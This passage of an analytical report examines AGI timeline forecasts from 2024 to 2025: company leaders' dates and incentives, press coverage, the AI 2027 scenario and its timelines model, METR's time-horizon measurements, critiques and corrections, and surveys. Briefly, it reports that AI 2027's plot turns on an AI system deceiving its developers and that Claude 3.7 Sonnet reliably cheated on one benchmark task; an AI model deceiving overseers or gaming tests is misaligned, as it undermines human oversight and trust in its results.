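Altman's milestone is also unclear. OpenAI has historically defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, according to Time, but VentureBeat quotes another of the company's definitions, systems "generally smarter than humans". In September 2025 Altman told the German newspaper *Die Welt* that AI would start to feel like superintelligence when it made discoveries people could not make on their own, which he called very plausible in a couple of years (Fortune, 2025). That is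 sooner than his few thousand days, but a system could make such a discovery and still be worse than a person at most jobs.

Anthropic's date became firmer as the company repeated it. In October Amodei said he thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In its March submission, Anthropic wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In the web summary, it wrote that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, and credited this view to Amodei's essay. But Amodei gives no such forecast in the essay's passage on timing, and he mentions 2027 when estimating the size of future computing clusters. Crediting the essay therefore made a new and stronger forecast look like an old one. The company may have become more confident over the winter, since it cited its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as further evidence.

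The milestone became slightly easier over the same five months. Amodei's list of properties included the ability to run millions of copies of the model, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Anthropic's list for the White House left this out but kept his phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

### Inside knowledge and interests

Company leaders knew how o1 and o3 performed while outsiders were still arguing about whether pretraining had stalled, and they knew what they planned to spend on the next round of training. This knowledge gives some weight to their predictions about the following year's models. It helps much less with the year after that, because nobody has trained those models yet. A chief executive also can't tell from an unreleased maths score how long it will take to get from a model that solves olympiad problems to one that works as a dependable employee.

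The company leaders also had money at stake. TechSpot noted that Altman made his prediction about superintelligence while OpenAI was trying to raise $6 billion to $6.5 billion. Amodei spoke at Davos while Anthropic was negotiating a $2 billion investment at a $60 billion valuation, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Chief Says AI Could Surpass 'Almost All Humans At Almost Everything'* (2025). Early dates help with hiring as well as fundraising, since an engineer who believes them will want to be there when AGI is built.

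Anthropic gave its dates in a lobbying document. The company asked the government for tighter export controls on chips, 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027, and a search for every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, so that AI could assist them. All of these requests would have been less urgent if powerful AI were due in 2045, and several would have brought Anthropic electricity or customers. Anthropic also asked the government to expand its capacity to test AI models, including the company's own, for national security risks. People who believed the forecast would be expected to ask for this, though a leading company can also afford testing more easily than a small one.

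Amodei was aware of the problem. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he wrote that he and Anthropic had said little about the benefits of AI partly because spending too much time "talking your book", a trader's phrase for promoting what one already owns, is bad for the soul. Altman sometimes tried to calm people down. On 20 January, amid rumours that OpenAI had already achieved AGI, he told his followers to cut their expectations a hundredfold (Fortune, 2025). The rumours came partly from hints posted by OpenAI's own employees.

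Interests alone don't explain who gave which date. Hassabis, whose laboratory belonged to a very profitable company, gave later dates than Amodei, but so did Altman, who needed more money than Amodei. A change in what one person says is more informative than the date itself, because the person's interests usually stay much the same. 80,000 Hours records that Hassabis went from saying ten years in the autumn to three to five in January, and o3 was announced in between. This looks like a response to evidence, although by March he was saying five to ten years for a vaguer milestone.

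Amodei's dates held fairly steady. In January 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he believed the country of geniuses would arrive within a year or two, consistent with what he had said at Davos a year earlier. He later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That margin is large for a forecast as specific as late 2026 or early 2027.

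### How the dates reached the public

At Davos, Amodei told *The Wall Street Journal*, "I don't know if it'll be 2027," as quoted by Windows Central. He thought it could plausibly take longer, though not "a whole bunch longer". The Express Tribune's *AI may surpass humans in most tasks by 2027* (2025) put the year in the headline and his doubts about it further down. ITdaily's *Anthropic CEO* shortened the quotation and left out his statement that it could plausibly take longer. Another Windows Central article reported that AI could be smarter than all humans "by next year", although he had said "almost all" and had not promised any year. Readers who followed AI through headlines that winter would have thought he had predicted AGI by 2027. Anthropic came close to making that prediction two months later.

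More careful journalists reached similar conclusions by talking to insiders. On 4 March 2025 Ezra Klein of *The New York Times* released an interview with Ben Buchanan, formerly the Biden White House's special adviser on AI. Klein said people from the laboratories and from government had been coming to him for months to say AGI was about to arrive. They had once expected it to take five to fifteen years and now expected it in two or three, during Donald Trump's second term. Klein thought they were right. Buchanan disliked the term AGI but agreed that systems deserving the name would quite likely appear during that presidency.

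Ten days later Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the same newspaper, wrote that one or more companies would probably claim to have created AGI in 2026 or 2027, and possibly in 2025. This forecast would come true if a company made the claim, whether or not it had built AGI. Roose did believe the technology was advancing very quickly, and he cited the reasoning models and statements by Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. He acknowledged that these men had an interest in exaggerating, but named experts outside the companies who were saying similar things, including Buchanan and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

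Buchanan had no AI company to promote, so his agreement was stronger evidence than agreement from one more chief executive would have been. It is less clear how independent his view was. He told Klein that AI, unlike earlier revolutionary technologies, had developed without Defense Department funding, and an official in that position would have learned much of what he knew about unreleased systems from the companies. The insiders who approached Klein came from the same laboratories whose leaders Roose quoted. A reader of *The New York Times* who treated Altman, Amodei, Buchanan, Klein and Roose as five independent sources would have counted some of the evidence several times.

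## The AI 2027 scenario and the model behind it (April 2025)

The company leaders Roose quoted had given dates without showing any calculation. On 3 April 2025, three weeks after his column, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* with research supplements. One supplement forecast when the superhuman coder (SC) would arrive and came with its simulation code, so readers could check how it produced the date. Some readers found errors and weak assumptions, and correcting them moved one of the model's main dates by more than two years.

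### The story

AI 2027, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, which is three to nine months ahead of its competitors. In mid-2025, AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer instead of only answering questions, look impressive in demonstrations but bungle ordinary errands. Later that year, OpenBrain builds data centres to train a model with 200 times the computation of GPT-4. By March 2027 it has a superhuman AI coder, which speeds up its own research. AI systems then take over the research, and OpenBrain has superintelligence by the end of the year.

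The story splits into two endings when the company's staff find evidence that their best system is deceiving them. In the "race" ending, the company keeps using the system for fear of losing its lead over China, and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the company stops using it, builds systems whose reasoning people can follow, and keeps control of them. The team wrote the race ending first and added the other to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. They say the scenario is not a recommendation.

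The AI 2027 team wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and began again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play companies, governments and AI systems. Their reviewers included dozens of specialists in AI governance and dozens in technical research, although some read only parts of the scenario, and reviewers could help make the story coherent without agreeing with its date. On the website, Yoshua Bengio recommends the scenario for raising important questions and adds that nobody has a crystal ball.

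Kokotajlo's record was a better reason to take the date seriously. In a scenario he wrote in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he foresaw chain-of-thought reasoning, export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. The team acknowledges that he also got many things wrong. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) puts events at about 70–90% of the pace in AI 2027.

### METR's time horizons

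The SC forecast relied heavily on a measurement METR had published a few weeks earlier. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, nearly all of them in software and AI research. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One task of about an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, and an eight-hour task is to make a tool that tests trading strategies much faster.

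METR had skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks and timed them, collecting more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours of work. It then ran each AI model about eight times on each task and fitted a curve to the results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time people take to do the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and zero into 50%. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so the horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Because the horizon is measured in human time, a model with a one-hour horizon may itself take five minutes or all night to finish a task. It will also still fail at some tasks that take people ten minutes.

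According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the paper's first version, had one of about 50 minutes. The horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. A later version of the paper gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. Horizons at an 80% success rate are four to six times shorter than at 50% but double about as fast. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calculates that models should therefore complete a task 80% of the time about 14 months after they can complete it half the time.

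Horizons may also have grown faster in the final year. Lifland and Jurkovic took a doubling time of 3.5 months since the start of 2024 from METR's first version. METR's later version gives 143 days, or 4.7 months, for models from 2024. METR says it has little confidence in this trend because it rests on only seven leading models, released in 2024 and early 2025.

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks are artificial. A computer can score them, and they rarely involve other people or changing circumstances. Models did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, though they improved on them at a similar rate. The human times also depend on who does the tasks. On some repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code.

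*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found a further problem with the scale. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, while outside that range difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had only just moved beyond that range, so some of the rapid growth before then may have come from the choice of tasks.

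The paper by Kwa and colleagues later passed peer review and appeared in the 2025 main track of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It is good evidence that AI was improving quickly and steadily at well-specified software tasks, but it can't show how long a horizon an AI needs before it can do all of a company's coding.

### From an hour to a month

METR chose one working month, 167 hours, as a horizon at which AI might become economically transformative or dangerous. Getting there from one hour takes about 7.4 doublings. At seven months per doubling, AI would reach that horizon 52 months after March 2025, in mid-2029, which is also METR's central estimate. At four months per doubling, it would take 30 months, until autumn 2027.

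Two people could therefore agree about everything AI could do in March 2025 and still make forecasts nearly two years apart, depending on whether they trusted the six-year trend or the latest year's. An error in the starting point matters much less. If the true horizon was half an hour instead of an hour, the date moves back by one doubling, or four to seven months. The required reliability matters more than the starting point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 80% success was 15 minutes, so a forecaster who wants month-long tasks done with 80% success must add two doublings, which gives autumn 2030 at the slower pace and spring 2028 at the faster one.

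### The first model: extending the trend

Lifland and Jurkovic called their simpler model "time horizon extension". They asked what time horizon a superhuman coder would need on METR's tasks, at 80% success, and when AI would reach it. Jurkovic was a part-time intern at METR and co-wrote its paper, and METR thanked Lifland for substantial feedback on a draft. The forecasters knew the data well, but METR's paper and *AI 2027* don't count as two independent findings that agree.

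| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon in March 2025, at 80% success | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Horizon needed for SC | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| Length of the first doubling | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
| Chance that all doublings take equally long | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that each takes 10% less time than the last | 45% | 40% |
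| Chance that each takes 10% more | 10% | 10% |
| Extra time for SC to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | 4 months (0.5 to 30) |

The ranges in brackets are 80% intervals, and the years are working years of 2,000 hours. The model also subtracts about a month because companies have better systems in-house than they have released.

Lifland thought an AI that could do six months of real work, as timed by the best programmers, would probably be enough for the job. He raised the figure to ten years to account for METR's tasks being tidier than real ones, and for its human testers being less skilled than the best programmers and unfamiliar with the code. His upper bound is 14,400 times his lower one, so METR's data hardly constrain this input.

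The computer then drew a value for each input from its range, calculated an arrival date, and repeated this thousands of times. Lifland's median arrival date for SC was August 2027, and Jurkovic's was also in 2027.

August 2027 is surprisingly early if the required horizon is ten years. Going from 15 minutes to ten working years takes about 16 doublings, which at a steady 4.5 months each would take until the spring of 2031. Two other assumptions brought the date forward. One was that AI would speed up AI research along the way. The other was that doublings might get shorter, which Lifland and Jurkovic called superexponential growth.

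### Doublings that get shorter

If the first doubling takes T months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the one before, then n doublings take

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T(1 − 0.9ⁿ)

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total approaches 10T, and infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first. If the first takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, at the end of 2028.

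| First doubling | 167 hours, all doublings equal | 167 hours, each 10% shorter | Infinite horizon, each 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Mid-2029 | Spring 2028 | Early 2031 |
| 4.5 months | End of 2027 | Spring 2027 | End of 2028 |
| 4 months | Autumn 2027 | Early 2027 | Mid-2028 |

The table starts from a one-hour horizon, but the last column would be the same from any starting point. If AI in March 2025 could manage only tasks that take a person 15 billionths of a second, instead of 15 minutes, Lifland's ten-year horizon would arrive more than 13 years later with equal doublings of 4.5 months. With shrinking doublings it would arrive about eight months later, so AI's starting ability hardly affects the date.

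The job's requirements also don't matter much. Lifland's required horizon was about 80 times longer than Jurkovic's, a difference that would take well over two years to cover if every doubling took equally long, but takes under eight months when each doubling is shorter than the last. This partly explains why two people with such different ideas of the job got medians in the same year.

The simulation stopped once it reached the required horizon, so no run used an infinite one. Lifland and Jurkovic also thought doublings might shorten, partly because the latest ones had been quicker. They argued that, for people, the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks, since someone who can plan and correct her mistakes over a month can probably do so over two. They admitted that this might not apply to AI, which had so far relied more on knowledge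 than on general reasoning. None of this justifies a reduction of 10% rather than 3%, or a start in March 2025.

### The second model: a benchmark and a list of gaps

Lifland gave more weight to the other model, "benchmarks and gaps". It starts from RE-Bench, a METR test of seven AI research engineering problems, such as speeding up a program that trains a model. Experts who attempted these problems had a median score of 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6 when it could make many attempts and keep the best.

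Lifland and Jurkovic used five of RE-Bench's problems. They dropped one because a model could succeed at it by luck, and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. They counted the benchmark as beaten when an AI averaged 1.5, about what they thought the best person could achieve in eight hours. The S-shaped curve they fitted to past scores reached 1.5 during 2026.

An AI with that score would still be far from a superhuman coder, so the forecasters listed what it would lack. They estimated how many months it would take to close each gap at the 2024 pace of progress. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gave its own estimates.

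| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complicated codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without automatic feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians, in months | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

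Only the month-long tasks and the cost and speed rows had much data behind them. The feedback row matters because it was unclear whether reasoning models' skill at problems that can be checked automatically would carry over to work that can't. On RE-Bench, an AI can check its score at any time. AI agents did so 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts did so about three times. Jurkovic estimated that learning to work without this feedback would take three months of progress, and FutureSearch's forecasters estimated eighteen. Lifland used a language model to multiply several guesses together and got a range of 0.8 to 45 months.

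The model also includes AI speeding up research, which shortens the time needed to close the gaps after AI beats RE-Bench. Lifland thought the first superhuman coder would make algorithms improve 8.5 times as fast, with the speed-up building gradually before then. Without the speed-up, his 42.5 months would run from late 2026 to about mid-2030, but his median was December 2028.

| SC medians published in April 2025, with 80% intervals | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
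|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon extension | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | – |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Overall judgement | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

Nobody's overall median was 2027. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* explains that FutureSearch added a year to its model's date because governments might intervene and companies might stumble or put other products first. The same model gave 2027 or 2032 depending on who supplied the inputs, so the five-year gap came from the forecasters' judgement.

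### titotal's critique

In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous writer and computational physicist, published a long critique of the timelines model. titotal had meant to ignore *AI 2027* and wait for its predictions to fail, but the scenario kept spreading, and people were making life decisions because of it.

titotal mainly criticized the shrinking-doublings curve, which runs to infinity whatever the starting horizon, and objected that the forecasters had given it 40–45% of the probability on very little argument. Even if a person finds the second month of a project easier than the second day, an AI may not, because it learns from examples and there are far more tutorials for short tasks than for year-long ones. The recent speed-up might also have been a one-off gain from training models to act as agents, a possibility METR itself had raised. titotal then fitted two curves, each with three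 adjustable numbers, to METR's data. Both matched the past about equally well, but by 2030 one had reached an infinite horizon and the other only a few months.

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2025) conceded that their thinking about the curve had been underdeveloped, but concluded that they should have given it more weight. They argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, which it can reach with a finite amount of progress only if doublings get shorter. The April supplement had been more cautious, noting in a footnote that METR grades an AI on whether it succeeds, not on whether it does better than a person. An AI could beat every human at thousand-year projects and still fail most of them, in which case its horizon would be finite. Even if the argument is right about the very long run, it doesn't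 show whether doublings were already getting shorter in 2025 at horizons between an hour and a month, the range that determines whether 2027 is likely.

titotal also ran the model backwards to see whether it matched the past. It didn't. The curves missed many of METR's earlier measurements, and the model implied that AI tools had already sped up research far more since 2022 than the 3–30% Jurkovic himself estimated. Lifland and Kokotajlo traced much of this to a bug. They had meant the speed-up from AI assistance to build slowly. If it was 1.1 at the start and would be 8.5 with a superhuman coder, it should have been 1.87 at the halfway point, but the code gave 3.06. With the bug fixed, the shrinking-doublings curve fitted the past much better and the equal-doublings curve fitted it worse. They admitted that the better fit was luck, since they had not run this check before publishing.

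The critique's third complaint was that the model understated the uncertainty. The code set the starting horizon at exactly 15 minutes, although METR's error bars were wide, and treated the 10% reduction as certain. titotal drew six curves, each with a plausible rationale, that put the superhuman coder anywhere from within a year to never. Lifland and Kokotajlo liked this part and said it would have suited their own blog. The complaint is only half right about the published intervals, because Lifland's ran from 2025 to 2039 in one model and past 2050 in the other. These intervals covered uncertainty about the inputs well enough, but could not cover the chance that the code was wrong or the curve badly chosen. Lifland relied on his later overall date to account for that.

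Two of titotal's findings concerned presentation. The simulation used the forecasters' own ranges, not the S-shaped curve through the RE-Bench scores. Lifland's range, September 2025 to January 2031, was much wider than the curve suggested. The project had also circulated a graph of rising time horizons that did not come from the model. According to its caption, each doubling got 15% easier, while the model used 10%. Members of the team plotted new AI systems on the graph as weak evidence for their forecast, and people who saw those systems land near the line could easily have thought the forecast was coming true. Lifland agreed that the graph did not represent the model.

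titotal was less convincing about the RE-Bench curve itself. Fitted freely, it levelled off at about 0.5, which would mean that AI had almost stopped improving at these problems. The team replied that the test's own reference solutions score 1.0, so a ceiling of 0.5 makes no sense. But that also means the ceiling came from their knowledge of the problems, and the trend in the scores could not have supplied it.

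### The corrections

Lifland had already revised both models in May, mostly after suggestions from another critic, Peter Johnson. The new version went up on the website in June, after titotal had written most of the critique, and the team had not announced it when the critique came out. The largest change was a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, which moved the time-horizon model's median 13 months later. Lifland also changed the model so that doubling times shrank from the start in only a quarter of the runs and could begin shrinking later in the others.

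| Lifland's SC median | April 2025 | May 2025 revision | With all corrections, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon extension | August 2027 | February 2029 | November 2029 |
| Benchmarks and gaps | December 2028 | March 2030 | – |

Fixing the speed-up bug alone shifted the forecast by about nine months. Together, the corrections to the time-horizon model lowered its estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. Lifland thought the chance would be lower still, though above 10%, if the model did not assume that each doubling takes less time than the last. The project paid titotal and Johnson $500 each.

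Lifland and Kokotajlo call a shift of this size normal in a young field. That is reasonable, and November 2029 lies well inside the first published interval. It is more troubling that most of the individual changes made the date later. If the original mistakes had been random, about half of the corrections should have made it earlier. The forecasters may have looked harder for errors when the model gave a late date than when it gave the date they expected. The people checking it may also have been sceptics, who looked for errors that made the date too early. Both explanations are probably true to some extent.

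The two sides disagreed most about what such a model is for. titotal said that people should not base life decisions on a model that has neither a strong theory behind it nor a good match with past data. Lifland replied that people have to assume something about AGI either way, since someone who ignores it when deciding whether to go to law school has in effect assumed that it is far away. He and Kokotajlo wrote that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". This is a good defence of building the model and publishing the code, since critics could not have found the bug if the forecast had been intuition alone. But readers also needed to know how much of the result was intuition. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, the supplement, originally opened without any warning about this. In December 2025 the team added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on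 intuitive judgment".

### What the forecasters themselves expected

The AI 2027 team began the first draft in January 2024 and set the story in 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median for AGI at the time. He had based that estimate on arguments about training models to act as agents and on a rough early version of the benchmarks-and-gaps reasoning. METR's measurements and the published simulation came later and served more as a check on the story than as its source.

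The check did change his mind a little. His median was 2027 from December 2022 until February 2025, when he moved it to 2028, according to the AI Futures Project's history of its forecasts. He gave the benchmarks-and-gaps argument as the main reason, and added that the slowdown in pretraining had probably made him more willing to accept it. By then the scenario was nearly finished. The team kept 2027 because it was still about their modal year, and partly because changing it would have been annoying. One of them later wrote, in a discussion under *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, that it was too late to rewrite the whole scenario to happen a year later. The first footnote on the website, which few readers probably read, did say that their medians were somewhat later and that the story showed "something like our mode".

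Lifland's median at publication was 2031. He had started much further away.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's AGI median | Lifland's AGI median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |

The two men's forecasts were eleven years apart in January 2024 and three years apart by April 2025, mostly because Lifland changed his. In 2021 he had deliberately discounted the short timelines of people in AI safety because he thought the field attracts people who expect AGI soon and that they are biased towards early dates. He no longer remembers exactly why he moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, but he thinks it was at least partly because he was spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. He attributes his next move, to 2032, to RE-Bench scores that were higher than he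 would have guessed and to early versions of the timelines model. Judging by his own later corrections, the published version of that model predicted the superhuman coder too early.

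## How far opinion had converged by mid-2025

When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Nobody polled the whole AI safety community, so it is harder to tell how many others in it expected AGI in 2027. The nearest substitutes are forecasting sites, surveys of people who follow the subject closely, and what individuals wrote at the time.

Besides Metaculus, forecasters used Manifold, where people bet on future events, mostly with play money. *Forecasting AGI*, a blog post from early 2025, collected the odds from both sites. AI Digest, a website that explains recent AI progress, surveyed its followers, and *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports the results. Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts, surveyed researchers from across AI, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covers its 2023 round. The latest dates in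 the table come from Ege Erdil, who wrote for Epoch AI and co-founded the start-up Mechanize.

| When | Who | Milestone | Median | Chance by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023, published January 2024 | 2,778 AI researchers (AI Impacts) | Unaided machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 | 10% |
| December 2024 | AI researchers, next round | The same | 2042 | – |
| December 2024 | Metaculus, stricter question | Four tests, one of them in robotics | 2031 | 25% |
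| November 2024 to January 2025 | 421 people (AI Digest) | Machines do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2030 | – |
| Early 2025 | Metaculus, easier question | Four easier tests | October 2026 | 50–75% |
| Early 2025 | Manifold | Any intellectual task a human can do | 2028 | 47% |
| February 2025 | Metaculus, stricter question | As in December | April 2030 | 25–50% |
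| March 2025 | Erdil | US economy grows by more than 5% a year | 2055–2060 or later | – |
| April 2025 | Erdil | Full automation of remote work | About 2045 | – |

None of these medians is 2027, though Manifold's comes close. Metaculus publishes the dates by which its users give a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of AGI, and the two ranges in the last column follow from those dates. In February 2025, users answering the stricter question gave about a one-in-three chance of AGI by the end of 2027, if the probability was spread evenly between the quartiles.

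### The two Metaculus questions

In early 2025 the medians on Metaculus's two AGI questions were three and a half years apart. The easier question is when a single system will be able to pass a conversational Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the maths section of the SAT (an American college entrance exam), and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from a limited amount of play. Language models could do some of this by 2024.

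The stricter question also has four conditions, but they are much harder. Its Turing test lasts two hours, and participants can exchange text, images and audio files while the judges try to identify the machine. The system must also be able to assemble a model car from written instructions, average 90% on the MMLU exam questions with no subject below 75%, and solve 90% of the APPS programming problems on the first attempt. *Forecasting AGI* noted that GPT-4o already scored 88.7% on MMLU. GPT-4 had scored only 22% on APPS, but coding ability was improving very fast, and robotics was the most likely bottleneck.

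Manifold's date for AGI was about two years earlier than the one from the stricter Metaculus question, which may be because Manifold's question leaves out robotics, is worded more loosely and was answered by different people. Manifold users gave a 14% chance of AGI before 2026, 47% before 2028 and 57% before 2029. Traders on Polymarket and Kalshi, where people bet real money, gave a 27% and a 24% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI in 2025. These odds were nearly twice Manifold's odds of AGI arriving by then, which is plausible because a company might announce AGI for publicity.

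The Metaculus dates moved earlier as more people answered. The median on the easier question moved from May 2027, with 1,531 forecasters, to October 2026, with 1,581. The median on the stricter question moved from November 2031, with 1,421 forecasters, to April 2030, with 1,499. OpenAI announced o3 the same winter, which probably explains at least some of the movement, though the newcomers may also have been more excited about AI than earlier forecasters. For a while, the claim that Metaculus forecasters expected AGI in 2027 was accurate only for the easier question, because the median on the stricter one was about four years later.

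### Two surveys in the same winter

AI Digest's survey, which ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, asked people by what year they saw a 50% chance that machines could do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

The respondents came mainly through AI Digest's Twitter account, newsletter and contacts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Three-quarters of respondents gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Epoch AI considers this combination of views fairly common in the AI safety community. The respondents were probably the closest anyone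 came that winter to a random sample of that community.

The survey's timing and recruitment should have favoured early dates. About two-thirds of the people on its leaderboard made their forecasts after the o3 announcement, and they generally expected higher AI test scores than those who answered earlier. Even so, half of the respondents put the 50% date at the very end of the decade or later, and a tenth put it after 2040. Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and helped run the survey, had a later median than the typical respondent.

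AI Impacts put its question to AI researchers the same winter, in December 2024, and got a 50% year of 2042. Some of the twelve-year gap comes from the wording, because "every task" includes physical work such as plumbing, which "every cognitive task" leaves out. The gap is still large enough to suggest that people who followed AI safety had come much closer to one another than to the rest of the field. AI Impacts did not publish the 2042 figure until September 2026, so anyone comparing the two groups in 2025 had to use the 2023 survey.

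The researchers' answers are not very coherent, however. In 2023 they gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027. Yet 80,000 Hours reports that their median estimate for AI being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033 was 5%. Research is one of those tasks, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong. Publishing papers on one kind of algorithm may do little to prepare someone to forecast the whole field. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They could also have been wrong, but AI researchers in general clearly had no consensus on 2027.

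### Dissents in print

Erdil and his colleague Matthew Barnett argued about AGI dates in an Epoch AI podcast released on 28 March 2025, *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away*. In the transcript, *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Barnett says he might have the earliest dates of anyone at Epoch AI and that Erdil has the latest. Their dates were decades apart, although they worked with the same data in the same small organisation.

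Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, gave a median of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work. He pointed out that most people would find even this aggressive, since economists such as William Nordhaus thought it might take more than a century. His median for rapid economic growth was later still, at 30 to 35 years or more, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*. Such growth presumably needs new factories and power stations as well as automated office work.

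Erdil does not think any existing trend implies that AI will automate everything within two or three years. He also expects AI agents to run into Moravec's paradox, the observation that some things people find hard, such as chess, have been much easier to automate than things they do without thinking, such as finding a cup in a cluttered kitchen. If the same is true of office work, a model that wins maths competitions may still be far from handling the unglamorous parts of an ordinary job.

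Erdil's most important disagreement with Kokotajlo is over what forecasters call a software-only singularity. In this scenario, AI improves the algorithms behind AI, the improved AI does the same thing faster, and its abilities grow rapidly without any more chips. Kokotajlo thinks this is likely and Erdil doesn't. One reason for doubt is that researchers have to test their ideas by running experiments, so a million automated researchers would still have to wait for the same computers.

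That argument affects the date of the superhuman coder less than one might expect, since Lifland's "benchmarks and gaps" date would be only about a year and a half later without any speed-up from AI research. The rest of his disagreement with Erdil must come from the steps after coding, or from how much each of them thinks benchmarks reveal. Epoch AI calls the value of benchmarks a crucial difference between them. Someone can expect scores to rise as fast as Lifland does and still forecast a late date because they think high scores are a poor guide to whether a machine can do a job.

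This makes the dispute hard to settle with test results. In AI Digest's survey, people with median forecasts later than 2030 predicted AI's 2025 scores slightly better than people with medians of 2030 or earlier, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*. They distinguish inventing a new method from building products with it, and from people changing how they work to use those products. Organisations change slowly even if researchers invent quickly. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their factories around them, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades too, with the slowest adoption in fields where mistakes can kill people.

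Most of this is compatible with an early date for AGI, because the definitions in the table concern what machines can do, not whether anybody uses them. It conflicts more directly with the story in *AI 2027*, in which AI remakes the world within months of automating its own research. There is also some evidence that adoption was faster than expected. AI Digest's respondents, who were more bullish than almost anyone, gave a median forecast of $16 billion for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. But customers can pay for a tool without reorganising their work around it, so this counts only a little against the Princeton argument.

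Thane Ruthenis argued against near-term AGI in *A Bear Case*, published on LessWrong in March 2025. He expected language models to keep improving at maths and programming but not to develop the general ability to carry a long project through. People overrated each new model, he thought, because talking to it felt like talking to somebody clever. He thought AGI would need a different approach, which he guessed would probably turn up in the 2030s. He still considered AGI extremely dangerous.

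### Which claim about 2027 people shared

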